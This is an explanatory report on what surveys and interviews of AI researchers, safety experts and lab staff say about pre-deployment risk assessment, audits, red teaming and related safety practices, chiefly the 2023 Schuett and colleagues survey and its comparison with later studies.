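# What AI researchers and lab staff say about pre-deployment risk assessment and other safety practices, and what their companies do

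## What have AI researchers been asked about safety practices?

A pre-deployment risk assessment is an AI company's attempt to work out, before a new model is put into use, what harm it could do. Researchers and policy specialists have urged AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to adopt this and other safety practices. These include outside audits and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Since 2019, several research teams have asked people in the field about such practices. The best-known result is from *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which found that 98% of 51 experts agreed that labs should assess risks, commission audits and use red teams before deploying powerful models.

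Press coverage tends to present results like this as the views of "AI researchers" or "AI experts". Tech Brew (2025), for instance, uses both terms for the 4,260 respondents to a University College London survey. These labels cover people with very different jobs, and the questions they answer vary at least as much.

### The practices, and when they happen

A lab first trains a model by adjusting its internal numbers using a very large body of data. It then refines and tests the model, often lets its own staff use it, and finally releases it to customers. Most of the practices below belong to the period between training and release, which can be long. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further revision before it released GPT-4 in 2023 (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*).

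The 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues included a statement that labs should identify, analyse and evaluate a powerful model's risks before deploying it. The manager of a new swimming pool does the same when she lists the ways a visitor could get hurt, works out how likely and how bad each one is, and decides whether to open or to hire another lifeguard first. The other checks supply much of the evidence for a lab's final judgement. A separate statement covered assessing risk before training, when there is no model to test and the lab can only reason about what it plans to build.

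A dangerous capability evaluation is narrower and tests whether a model can do a particular harmful thing, such as help with a cyberattack or manipulate people. Labs want to know this even if the model may never do it unprompted. They can run these tests on a partly trained model, on the finished one, and again after release, when they have learnt more about what it can do and how people use it. Before GPT-4 came out, OpenAI commissioned the Alignment Research Center, an outside organisation, to test it for abilities such as persuasion and long-range planning.

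Red teamers look for a model's weaknesses and for ways to misuse it. They usually work on a model that is close to release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says their advantage over a fixed test is that they can adapt to the system they are testing. It also warns against being reassured when a red team finds nothing, because red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources, and their results vary with who is on the team and what instructions they have. The statement in the 2023 survey was about *external* red teams, although its short label is just "red teaming".

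A third-party model audit is an examination of the model by a body outside the company, and the 2023 statement places it before deployment. The line between an audit and external red teaming is blurry in practice and depends mostly on independence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. It gave one company half marks for external auditors because its framework mentioned outside red teams but did not specify that auditors would be independent. In ordinary speech, "audit" could also mean either that outsiders test a model themselves or that they check the quality of the company's own tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies, has a separate indicator for each.

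A governance audit looks at the company instead of the model. It checks who can stop a release, who sees the test results, and whether the board hears about bad ones. An auditor does similar work when checking how an airline trains its pilots and records faults, without inspecting any particular aircraft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, cites earlier work on airline safety audits and on food-safety law. A governance audit isn't tied to a fixed point between training and release, so a lab could commission one in a year when it releases nothing.

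Internal deployment is the stage at which a lab's own staff use a model, for example to write code, often before the public can. This use can still put people outside the lab at risk. The 2023 survey included a statement that labs should treat internal deployment much like external deployment, including in risk assessment. A lab that followed it would have to finish an assessment before its staff started using the model, which may be well before the public launch. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed generally used the term "internal deployment" more broadly, to mean keeping a model from public or commercial release, but not necessarily from government agencies.

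### Four groups behind one label

Authors at machine-learning conferences are the easiest group to survey in large numbers, because their names are on their papers. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed authors from two leading conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). AI Impacts, a research group, has polled authors repeatedly since 2016, and published its 2023 round as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). For its fourth round, it contacted people who had published at six venues, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The news site Cybernews also included preprint authors in its October 2026 survey, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Researchers can publish machine-learning papers without knowing anything about audits or release decisions, so their views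 on these may be those of informed laypeople. These samples also represent lab researchers poorly. AI Impacts thinks they are probably under-represented in its latest round, because their employers publish less and less at the venues it used.

Schuett and colleagues surveyed AI safety and governance experts, people at universities, think tanks, nonprofits and labs who study safety practices. About half of the respondents worked at an AI lab, but the survey was not a poll of lab staff in general, because the team chose people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance. An engineer who works on making training runs cheaper, for example, would probably not have been chosen.

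Lab employees as a whole are a larger and more mixed group, and they are hard to survey. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, opened an anonymous survey to staff at six labs, with questions about raising concerns. Anonymity makes it hard to verify that respondents work where they claim to, so AIWI relies on controlled recruitment routes, checks for inconsistent answers, and trivia that only an insider would know. Researchers also disagree on which companies count. AIWI's six include Microsoft AI, while Field and colleagues limited the term "frontier AI company" to xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

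A company's questionnaire answers are its official account, not anyone's personal opinion. The Future of Life Institute emailed 35 questions to nine companies in April 2026, and five replied. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), from an earlier edition, shows an example of the format. A company could link to a public whistleblowing policy, explain why its policy was private, report that it had none, or tick "prefer not to answer". The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims. Its letter grades come from a panel of seven outside experts, so the same document contains both the companies' descriptions of themselves and other people's opinions of them.

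### Four kinds of question

One could ask a lab researcher whether labs should commission red teams, whether a red team would find the faults that matter, whether her employer commissions red teams, and whether she has ever reported a fault herself. She could consistently answer yes to the first and third questions and no to the second and fourth.

The 2023 expert survey asked what labs should do, without specifying when they should start or asking respondents for their reasons. Someone who thinks a practice is urgent can therefore give the same answer as someone who thinks it will matter in five years.

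Interviews are better suited than rating scales to asking whether a practice would work. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each, and spent part of that time on possible safeguards and regulatory limits. Interviewees had time to explain why a remedy might be worse than the problem it was meant to solve.

Answers to questions about an employer's conduct are reports rather than opinions, so their accuracy depends on what respondents know and are willing to disclose. The company questionnaires fall into this category, as do parts of *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of 17 people in or close to red teaming in China that included questions about their daily work and strategies. The interviewees included in-house red teamers, product managers and university researchers, who presumably each saw a different part of the process.

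Respondents are less often asked about their own conduct. In one example, described in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), Movchan Agency asked AI workers whether they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. The answers depend on memory and candour, but the question is at least about past events.

Several of the most widely quoted surveys mostly ask for forecasts. AI Impacts asks, among other things, when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and how likely AI is to lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. A high estimate of the danger suggests that the respondent wants labs to do something, but not which measures they would favour. The University College London team also collected worries in people's own words. They tried automated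 sorting on the thousands of replies before deciding to read and code them by hand, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Hand-coded replies give more detail than tick-box answers, but the categories depend on the coder's judgement.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a letter signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies who want the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signatures show support for that text, but unlike a survey, the letter gave employees no way to record disagreement. We also cannot tell from the number of signatures how many people read the letter and declined to sign.

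### How agreement becomes a number

Schuett and colleagues presented 50 statements, nearly all of the form "AGI labs should do X". They used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and "AGI labs" to mean the companies trying to build it, plus others such as Microsoft and Meta that do similar research. Respondents rated each statement on a Likert scale, a set of ordered answers that researchers convert to numbers. "Strongly agree" counted as 2 and "somewhat agree" as 1, the two matching answers for disagreement counted as −2 and −1, and the midpoint, "neither agree nor disagree", counted as 0.

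The mean agreement is the average of these numbers. Respondents could also choose "I don't know". The authors left those answers out of the mean but kept them in the total when they calculated percentages.

The two measures can rank practices differently. Suppose ten people rate a practice: five strongly agree, two somewhat agree, one somewhat disagrees and two don't know. The mean is (10 + 2 − 1) / 8, or about 1.4, and 70% agree. If all ten somewhat agree with another practice, its mean is lower, at 1.0, but 100% agree. A percentage that combines "somewhat" and "strongly" agree measures how widespread support is but not how strong it is. The mean partly reflects strength, but using it means assuming that the step from "neither" to "somewhat" is as big as the step from "somewhat" to "strongly".

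The survey had 51 respondents, so each person's answer changes a result by about two percentage points. Only 30 of the 50 statements required an answer. Those on governance audits and internal deployment were optional, so fewer people may have answered them.

### Who gets invited, and who replies

The 51 experts were a purposive sample, chosen for their expertise rather than at random. This is a sensible way to consult a small field, but "98% of respondents" does not mean "98% of AI researchers", because most AI researchers had no chance to answer. Recruiting through personal contacts can narrow a sample further. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that filmed interviews with current and former lab staff in 2026, found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý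 výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts and heard from 51, a response rate of 55.4%. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its fourth round and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they approached, or about 14%. A high response rate suggests that the replies reflect the views of the people invited, but it doesn't correct for relevant people missing from the invitation list. A low rate biases the results most when people who don't reply think differently from those who do.

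The main surveys and interview studies from 2019 to 2026, by year of fieldwork unless marked:

| Year | Study | Who answered | Answers | Type of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 524 | What should happen; trust in institutions |
| 2023 | Schuett and colleagues | Safety and governance experts, including lab staff | 51 | What labs should do |
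| 2023 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Conference and journal authors | 2,778 | Mainly forecasts and concerns |
| 2024 | University College London, in Tech Brew | AI researchers worldwide | 4,260 | Benefits, risks and worries |
| 2024 | AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Authors at six venues | 1,580 analysed | Mainly forecasts and concerns |
| 2025 | Field and colleagues | Researchers, 11 of them current or former lab staff | 25 interviews | Forecasts; what would work |
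| 2025 (published) | *Organization Matters* | People in or close to red teaming in China | 17 interviews | What employers and respondents do |
| 2026 | Future of Life Institute | AI companies, as companies | 5 of 9 | What the company does |
| 2026 | Palisade Research, in SMARTmania | Current and former lab staff | 12 published interviews | Views on risk and on working at a lab |
| 2026 | Cybernews, in Playtech | Authors of papers and preprints | 103 | Forecasts; whether to slow development |

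## How strongly do experts support risk assessment, audits and red teaming?

Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, sent out their survey in April 2023, about six weeks after GPT-4 was released. AI labs had no agreed list of good practices at the time, and the team wanted to find out which practices specialists already supported and which needed more work. They hoped that labs would adopt the well-supported ones voluntarily, and that standards bodies and regulators could build on them.

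### How the survey worked

The team first picked sectors (AI labs, universities, civil society and a small group of others), then organisations in each sector, then experts in each organisation. It also added some experts who worked elsewhere. Of the 92 people invited, 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May. During that time the team invited the same 92 people to a one-hour online workshop and reminded the 21 who attended to fill in the survey. It collected opinions separately from names, which should have made it easier for lab staff to criticise their employers' practices.

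The 50 statements were drawn from practices already in place at individual labs, practices labs had said they would adopt, proposals in the research literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. They ranged from background checks on board members to rewards for outsiders who report faults. Between 36 and 39 people answered each of the 20 optional statements.

The median respondent took 11 minutes, which is about 13 seconds per statement for someone who rated all 50. That is long enough to decide whether audits sound like a good idea, but not to think through who would pay for them or what a lab should do about a bad result.

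Respondents rated a statement that labs should take "extensive measures" to work out what risks a powerful model poses before releasing it. Another statement said that labs should "commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". The red-teaming statement was nearly identical to the one on audits, but with "external red teams" in place of the audits.

### What 98% agreement consists of

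Seven practices reached 98% agreement: risk assessment, model audits, red teaming, dangerous capability evaluations, restrictions on how people can use a powerful model, monitoring of models after release, and an internal check for possible harms before a lab publishes research.

For each of the seven practices with 98% agreement, 50 of the 51 respondents agreed and one did not. The other response was "neither agree nor disagree" for risk assessment, "I don't know" for dangerous capability evaluations, "somewhat disagree" for model audits, and "strongly disagree" for red teaming. The published totals don't show whether the same person was the exception each time.

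The mean scores for these practices differ slightly on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Risk assessment averaged 1.90, with 47 of 51 people strongly agreeing, three somewhat agreeing and one choosing the midpoint. Red teaming averaged 1.76, with 42 strongly agreeing, eight somewhat agreeing and one strongly disagreeing.

The gaps at the top of the ranking are too small to show that experts prefer model audits to red teaming. If the one person who strongly opposed red teaming had strongly supported it instead, its mean would have been 1.84, above the 1.80 for model audits.

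Agreement was high across the rest of the list too. The mean over all 50 statements was 1.39, between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". Of the 2,285 answers, 103 (4.5%) expressed disagreement, or about two per respondent. A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements, and a majority strongly agreed with 28. In *New Survey*, a summary published that June, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues called the support for many of the practices "overwhelming".

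### Where support thins out

Because respondents opposed so little, the differences in support between practices are more informative than the overall consensus. The table below covers 15 of the 50 practices. In each row, the remaining respondents chose "neither agree nor disagree".

| Labs should... | Answers | Agree | Disagree | Don't know | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 51 | 98.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.90 |
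| Test for dangerous capabilities | 51 | 98.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.88 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 51 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.80 |
| Commission external red teams | 51 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.76 |
| Report accidents and near misses | 51 | 96.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.72 |
| Assess risks before training | 51 | 94.1% | 5.9% | 0% | 1.65 |
| Publish results of internal risk assessments | 37 | 86.5% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 1.43 |
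| Commission outside audits of governance | 37 | 86.5% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 1.34 |
| Treat major updates like new models | 51 | 80.4% | 13.7% | 2.0% | 1.14 |
| Adopt enterprise risk management | 51 | 56.9% | 5.9% | 25.5% | 1.00 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 51 | 72.5% | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.90 |
| Notify people a model will harm | 36 | 55.6% | 5.6% | 22.2% | 0.89 |
| Let other labs scrutinise models | 39 | 59.0% | 15.4% | 17.9% | 0.72 |
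| Avoid jumps in capability | 37 | 56.8% | 16.2% | 10.8% | 0.64 |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 38 | 42.1% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 0.44 |

Respondents supported audits of models much more strongly than audits of companies. 84% strongly agreed that labs should pay outsiders to examine a powerful model, but only 46% strongly agreed that labs should pay outsiders to examine their governance. Total agreement differed less, at 98.0% and 86.5%, because many more people chose "somewhat agree" for governance audits. Only one person out of 37 opposed them.

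Support for risk assessment also depends on when it would happen. Nearly everyone wanted labs to assess a powerful model before deploying it, and almost as many wanted an assessment before training. Fewer agreed that labs should treat a significant update to a released model much like a new model, and in particular repeat the risk assessment. Seven people disagreed, and mean agreement was lower, at 1.14. It was lower still, at 0.97, for the statement that labs should treat internal deployment like external deployment. Labs update their models often, so a rule that covered updates would require far more assessments than one that covered only new models. The 98% figure doesn't measure how many respondents would accept this extra work.

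Enterprise risk management is a system for managing risk across a whole organisation rather than separately in each department. A hospital might use it to track drug errors, fire hazards and data leaks together. In the survey's version, the lab would focus mainly on its effects on society. The mean response was 1.0, and a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know", the highest share for any statement.

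Four of the five lowest-scoring practices involve telling outsiders about a model, or letting them examine it, before release. The outsiders are other labs in two of these practices, a state actor in another, and the people the model will harm in the fourth. Notifying other labs was the only practice without majority support. Of 38 people, 16 were in favour, five were opposed, and 17 were neutral or didn't know, so the low score reflects doubt or indifference more than opposition.

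The remaining practice in the bottom five was avoiding jumps in capability, which means not deploying a model much more capable than any existing one. It drew the highest share of disagreement in the survey, though only six of 37 people disagreed.

Experts were mildly in favour of avoiding hype and more divided over open-sourcing, but the two statements had similar mean scores. The statement that labs should not open-source powerful models (release them for anyone to download and run) unless they can show that it is safe had a mean of 1.25, with 29 people strongly agreeing and seven disagreeing. The statement that labs should avoid creating hype had a mean of 1.18, with 17 people strongly agreeing and one disagreeing.

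The order of the lowest-rated practices is no more reliable than the order of the highest-rated ones. The 95% confidence interval for the mean rating of notifying other labs runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, which includes the mean ratings for avoiding capability jumps and for scrutiny by other labs. But the gap between these three practices and pre-deployment risk assessment is far too large for a few answers to explain.

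### Why some practices scored lower

Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons. They guess at the causes of several low scores, and the other results make some of these guesses more plausible than others.

Unfamiliarity is the most convincing explanation for the result on enterprise risk management. The statement gave two frameworks as examples, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from the International Organization for Standardization, and the authors suspect that many respondents knew neither. They think they should have described the idea more simply. A similarly phrased statement on information security standards scored 1.48 and received about half as many "don't know" answers.

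But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because the mean excludes "I don't know" answers. Of the 38 people who rated enterprise risk management, nine were neutral or opposed. Some of them may have been guessing at what the term meant, while others may have understood it well and thought it was paperwork.

The survey paper also suggests that governance audits scored lower than model audits because fewer people had heard of them. Only two of the 37 people who answered chose "I don't know", so most felt they understood the idea well enough to rate it. They may still have understood it less clearly than model audits, and "somewhat agree" is a natural answer when an idea sounds sensible but vague. The idea has had more attention since. Dreksler, one of the survey's authors, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026 with people from more than 20 organisations. If unfamiliarity held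 the score down in 2023, governance audits would probably score higher now.

The low scores on notifying people may reflect doubts about whether it is feasible. The statement about notifying state actors didn't specify which ones were appropriate. The paper speculates that this ambiguity reduced support for a related statement, on registering large training runs with a state actor, which had a mean score of 1.06. It is even harder to identify in advance the people whom a general-purpose model will harm, which may be why 22% answered "I don't know" to the statement about notifying them.

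However, respondents strongly supported the statement that labs should report accidents and near misses to "appropriate state actors and other AGI labs", with a mean of 1.72. If respondents were mainly worried about whom to contact in government, they should have worried about it here too. They weren't against labs talking to each other either, since nobody disagreed that labs should share information about security threats and incidents.

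The unpopular practices may have scored low because they take place before a release. Announcing a new model in advance might delay the launch or reveal a company's plans, whereas reporting a past accident does neither. Some respondents may also have thought that advance notice would backfire, for example by leading a rival lab to rush out its own model. This explanation fits the scores, but like the authors' own explanations, it's a guess about motives.

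Legal concerns may also keep labs from adopting good practices. Among the possible obstacles, workshop participants listed competition law, which could make it risky for labs to cooperate, and liability, since a plaintiff could use a lab's own list of known risks against it in court. The paper reports these as points from the discussion, so one can't tell how many participants shared them or whether they affected anyone's ratings.

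The authors think that notifying other labs may be more feasible than respondents assumed. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and Claude on the same day, which they think was probably not a coincidence. This is thin evidence, because a company can learn of a rival's launch date from journalists, customers or gossip without formal notice.

Respondents supported some very expensive practices more than governance audits, which would presumably cost much less. The mean score was 1.69 for having a significant fraction of a lab's employees work on safety rather than on making models more capable, and nobody disagreed. The mean was 1.40 for eventually making information security as good as that of intelligence agencies.

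A narrower version of the explanation is that respondents disliked practices that would put a lab at a disadvantage against its competitors. This fits the statement on capability jumps well, because a lab that followed it would have to hold back its best product for being so much better than everyone else's. It fits scrutiny by other labs less well, because lab staff rated that practice higher than other respondents did, even though it would put their own employers at a disadvantage. That difference wasn't statistically significant, however.

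Respondents may also have objected on principle. The statement on capability jumps made no exception for a model that a lab had shown to be safe, so someone could reasonably support careful testing but reject a ban that applied regardless of the test results. Interviews with the six people who disagreed would have revealed more about their reasons than further analysis of the scores.

### Abstract statements, and where they came from

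Schuett and colleagues suspect that agreement was so high partly because the statements were abstract. They expect that it would have been lower if they had specified how labs should carry out each practice. They describe the high agreement as "a feature, not a bug", because others can work out the details of practices that have broad support.

Their argument rests on a simple model of how good practice becomes law. Companies first try different practices, and some of these become accepted as the best. Standards bodies then write them into standards, and finally lawmakers write the standards into law. The survey was meant to help mainly with the second step, agreeing on the best practices.

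An abstract question is reasonable for that purpose. Drafting a detailed standard for model audits would make little sense if most specialists thought audits were useless, and the survey gives good evidence that the specialists it reached did not think so. It is much less helpful later, when a standards committee has to decide how much access auditors get, who chooses them, and whether a lab may release a model that has failed. Two people who strongly agree with audits could disagree on all of these. According to the survey paper, the "why", "how" and "when" are "still very much up for debate".

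In 2025 The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two anonymous assessments of the survey. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that both evaluators rated the paper highly and thought it valuable for policy. They also disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation. *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warns that safety-minded people may be over-represented among the respondents, and that it is hard to tell from abstract agreement what happens in practice.

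The second evaluator pointed out that some of the statements came from what labs already did or planned to do, and that about half of the respondents worked at labs. To some extent, then, lab staff were judging their own employers' practices. High agreement on those statements would be unsurprising and wouldn't show that experts wanted labs to change.

The origins of the most popular statements are good evidence for this. The authors give pre-deployment risk assessment and dangerous capability evaluations as examples of things that labs already did. They cite OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), among other sources, for the first and OpenAI's work on GPT-4 for the second. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says the company had been evaluating the model and testing it adversarially since training ended in August 2022. The authors also describe red teaming as already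 common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Model audits were a plan rather than an existing practice. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it was important that efforts like its own "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems". A few months later, survey respondents rated a statement recommending much the same thing. OpenAI also said, more tentatively, that independent review before *training* might become important at some point, but the survey had no statement on that.

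By contrast, governance audits came from the research literature and scored 1.34. The paper found no public sign that any lab had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team, and the mean scores for these were between 1.29 and 1.39. So practices that labs had already adopted or announced tended to score higher than those they hadn't.

Existing practice can't explain the whole ranking. Incident reporting also came from the literature, and it scored 1.72. Risk assessment before training scored 1.65, although the survey team found no public information that any lab did it. OpenAI already recommended identity checks on customers, but these scored only 1.35.

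Even where the pattern holds, experts may approve of what labs do because they are used to it or work there, or labs may have started with the practices that their own specialists already considered most important. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The objection casts less doubt on the claim that experts supported pre-deployment risk assessment than on the idea that they were criticizing the labs, since a respondent could strongly agree with the statement and believe that every major lab was already doing enough.

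The paper concludes that labs need to improve their risk management, and should seriously consider appointing a chief risk officer and setting up an internal audit team. One of the evaluators struggled to see how this followed from the results. The survey shows that most respondents favoured these measures, but it didn't ask what labs were already doing. For that, the authors relied on their own search of public information, which could have missed arrangements that companies kept private.

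At the end of the survey, respondents could name practices they thought were missing, and they came up with 50 more. Their answers suggest what a list with different origins might have contained. They included protecting whistleblowers, capping the size of models, and reporting on how far a model can automate AI research. Only two ideas, an internal review board and a merge-and-assist clause, came from more than one person. A merge-and-assist clause is usually understood as a lab's promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI safely, and to help it instead. Several people also raised the need to balance profit against the benefit to society, which none of the 50 original statements had addressed directly.

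## Do other surveys of researchers and experts agree?

The results of the 2023 survey would be more convincing if people outside its small group of specialists gave similar answers. Published machine-learning researchers answered some related questions in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues and in the series that includes AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked specialists in several kinds of risk which safety measures would work. None of these surveys used the 50 statements from the 2023 survey, so any comparison relies on questions that are similar at best.

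### Review before publication

Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey. They contacted researchers who had papers at the 2018 NeurIPS or ICML conference, and researchers who had papers there in 2015 and had already taken part in the 2016 round of the AI Impacts series. The median respondent took about 17 minutes, and one in ten respondents won a $250 gift card.

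The team also looked up public information on a random sample of people who hadn't replied. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics (80% against 68%) and PhD students (33% against 20%), and their work had fewer citations. The results therefore overrepresent junior academics, although the team saw no worrying level of response bias.

The question closest to company safety practice was about pre-publication review. The survey defined this as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication whenever work has some chance of doing harm. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to change what they published. Respondents rated the statement that machine-learning institutions, including firms, governments and universities, "should practice pre-publication review", taking into account downsides such as the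 time it would take researchers.

Of the 373 people asked this question, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed. A third disagreed, 14% of them strongly, and 6% chose "I don't know".

In 2023, 98% of the experts who rated a similar practice, an internal check for possible harms before a lab publishes research, agreed with it. The wording of the 2019 question could account for some of the gap, because it reminded people of the burden, set a minimum effort, covered universities as well as companies, and offered no neutral answer. The timing could also have contributed, since the 2019 survey came before ChatGPT and GPT-4 made the harms of AI a public issue. The difference between the two groups probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI safety, or who wanted it to have a higher priority, were more likely to support review, so safety specialists would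 probably agree more often than conference authors even if both groups answered the same question.

Support for pre-publication review is not evidence of support for pre-deployment risk assessment, because the two safeguards cover different risks. Pre-publication review covers what other people could do with the ideas, code or data in a paper. The authors can settle it in a meeting, and may decide to cut a section. A risk assessment covers what will happen when people use a particular system, so it requires testing that system and estimating who will use it and how. A lab can release a chatbot to millions of customers without publishing a paper on how it works, so there is no paper to review, and a university group can publish a new training method without ever deploying a system.

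The two overlap when researchers publish the model itself. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use maliciously. It first published a paper with a smaller version, and released the full model eight months later. The conference authors seem to have distinguished between publishing an idea and publishing a working model. 84% said that researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time, but only 22% said the same of the trained model.

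### Trust in companies and other bodies

Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how much they would trust various organisations to act in the public's best interests if those organisations could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI. Each respondent rated five organisations, picked at random from a longer list, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust).

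| Organisation | Mean trust (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 |
| An intergovernmental AI research body similar to CERN | 2.08 |
| European Union | 1.98 |
| United Nations | 1.74 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 |
| Google | 1.35 |
| US government | 0.94 |
| Amazon | 0.88 |
| Facebook | 0.58 |

Each score is based on about 100 to 130 ratings, too few to tell whether respondents trusted OpenAI or Google more, but enough to show that they trusted scientific bodies more than any company. The technology companies on the list, including three Chinese ones, averaged 0.98, or about "not too much trust".

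The question was about who should have influence over AI, so the answers don't show whether respondents support outside audits, though people who don't trust companies to act in the public interest have a reason to want someone to check on them. A respondent could trust a CERN-like body to build AI and have no opinion on whether auditors would find the faults in a commercial model. The company scores are also old, since they date from 2019, before Anthropic existed and just after OpenAI changed from a nonprofit to a company with capped profits.

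The survey also asked how important it was for technology companies and governments to carefully manage various issues over the next ten years. On a scale from 0 to 3, preventing critical failures, such as an AI system causing a power cut lasting several days, averaged 2.57. Making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" averaged 2.35. Almost every issue scored above 2, so the answers mainly show that researchers thought a lot needed careful management. The survey didn't ask how companies should do this.

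### More safety research

The AI Impacts surveys are much larger and repeat most of their questions each round, so they can show whether opinion has changed. To keep the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* short, AI Impacts gave each participant a random subset of the questions, so the number of people who answered any one question can be well below the total number of participants.

One of the repeated questions is how much priority AI safety research should have compared with today. Zhang and colleagues asked almost the same question.

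| Fieldwork | Survey | "More" or "much more" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Impacts, as reported by Zhang and colleagues | 47% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 68% |
| 2023 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 70% |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts, in Portfolio | 72% |

The table omits the 2022 round, which would fall between the second and third rows. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the share did not change substantially between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts did not publish the fourth round until September 2026, so the newest figure is nearly two years old and predates most of the models and incidents that people now argue about.

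The figure rose by about 20 points between 2016 and 2019 and has hardly changed since. Zhang and colleagues warn that a change of definition may explain some of the rise. The 2016 survey defined safety research as work mainly aimed at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities, and its examples included long-term existential risk and policy research. The 2019 version dropped both examples and described safety research as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, goals that few engineers would oppose.

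The definition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. AI Impacts changed few of its questions between 2016 and 2022, and the older version of its safety question kept the original examples. If the 2022 respondents saw that version, about seven in ten wanted more safety research under the broader definition too.

The percentage can stay stable even if the amount of safety research that researchers want changes, because they compare that amount with what exists "today". If the field has grown since 2019, people who answer "more" now are asking for a higher total than people who gave the same answer then.

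People who want more safety research can also hold rather different views on other questions. In the 2023 round, 55% of respondents thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. If similar people answered both questions, some of them must also have been among the 70% who wanted more safety research. Both views are reasonable for someone who thinks the public worries about the wrong things.

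The fourth round shows a similar split over the pace of development. Asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster rate, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, according to Portfolio. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. A large majority wanted more safety research, but only about a third wanted AI as a whole to slow down.

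Opinion on the pace of AI development may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable models. This can't be read as a rise from 34%, because a person could want companies to slow work on those models and still welcome fast progress in medical imaging or translation.

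The fourth round also gives some idea of what researchers would want a risk assessment to look for. Among respondents, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. A lab that tested its models only for help with weapons and cyberattacks would miss the harms that worried respondents most.

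Unlike these surveys, *Expert Survey* (2025) asked which safety research deserved the extra attention. Researchers in industry, universities and civil society rated 105 areas of technical research in AI reliability and security by how important they were and how easy it would be to make progress. The results are meant to help funders and researchers decide what to work on. They don't tell a lab what to do before a release, although better methods would presumably make its tests more reliable.

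### Would audits and risk assessments work?

Uuk and colleagues covered a subject much closer to that of the 2023 survey, but they asked whether safety measures would reduce harm rather than whether labs should adopt them. Respondents could believe a measure would reduce harm and still oppose it, just as someone might accept that daily hygiene inspections of restaurants would prevent a lot of food poisoning but object to the cost.

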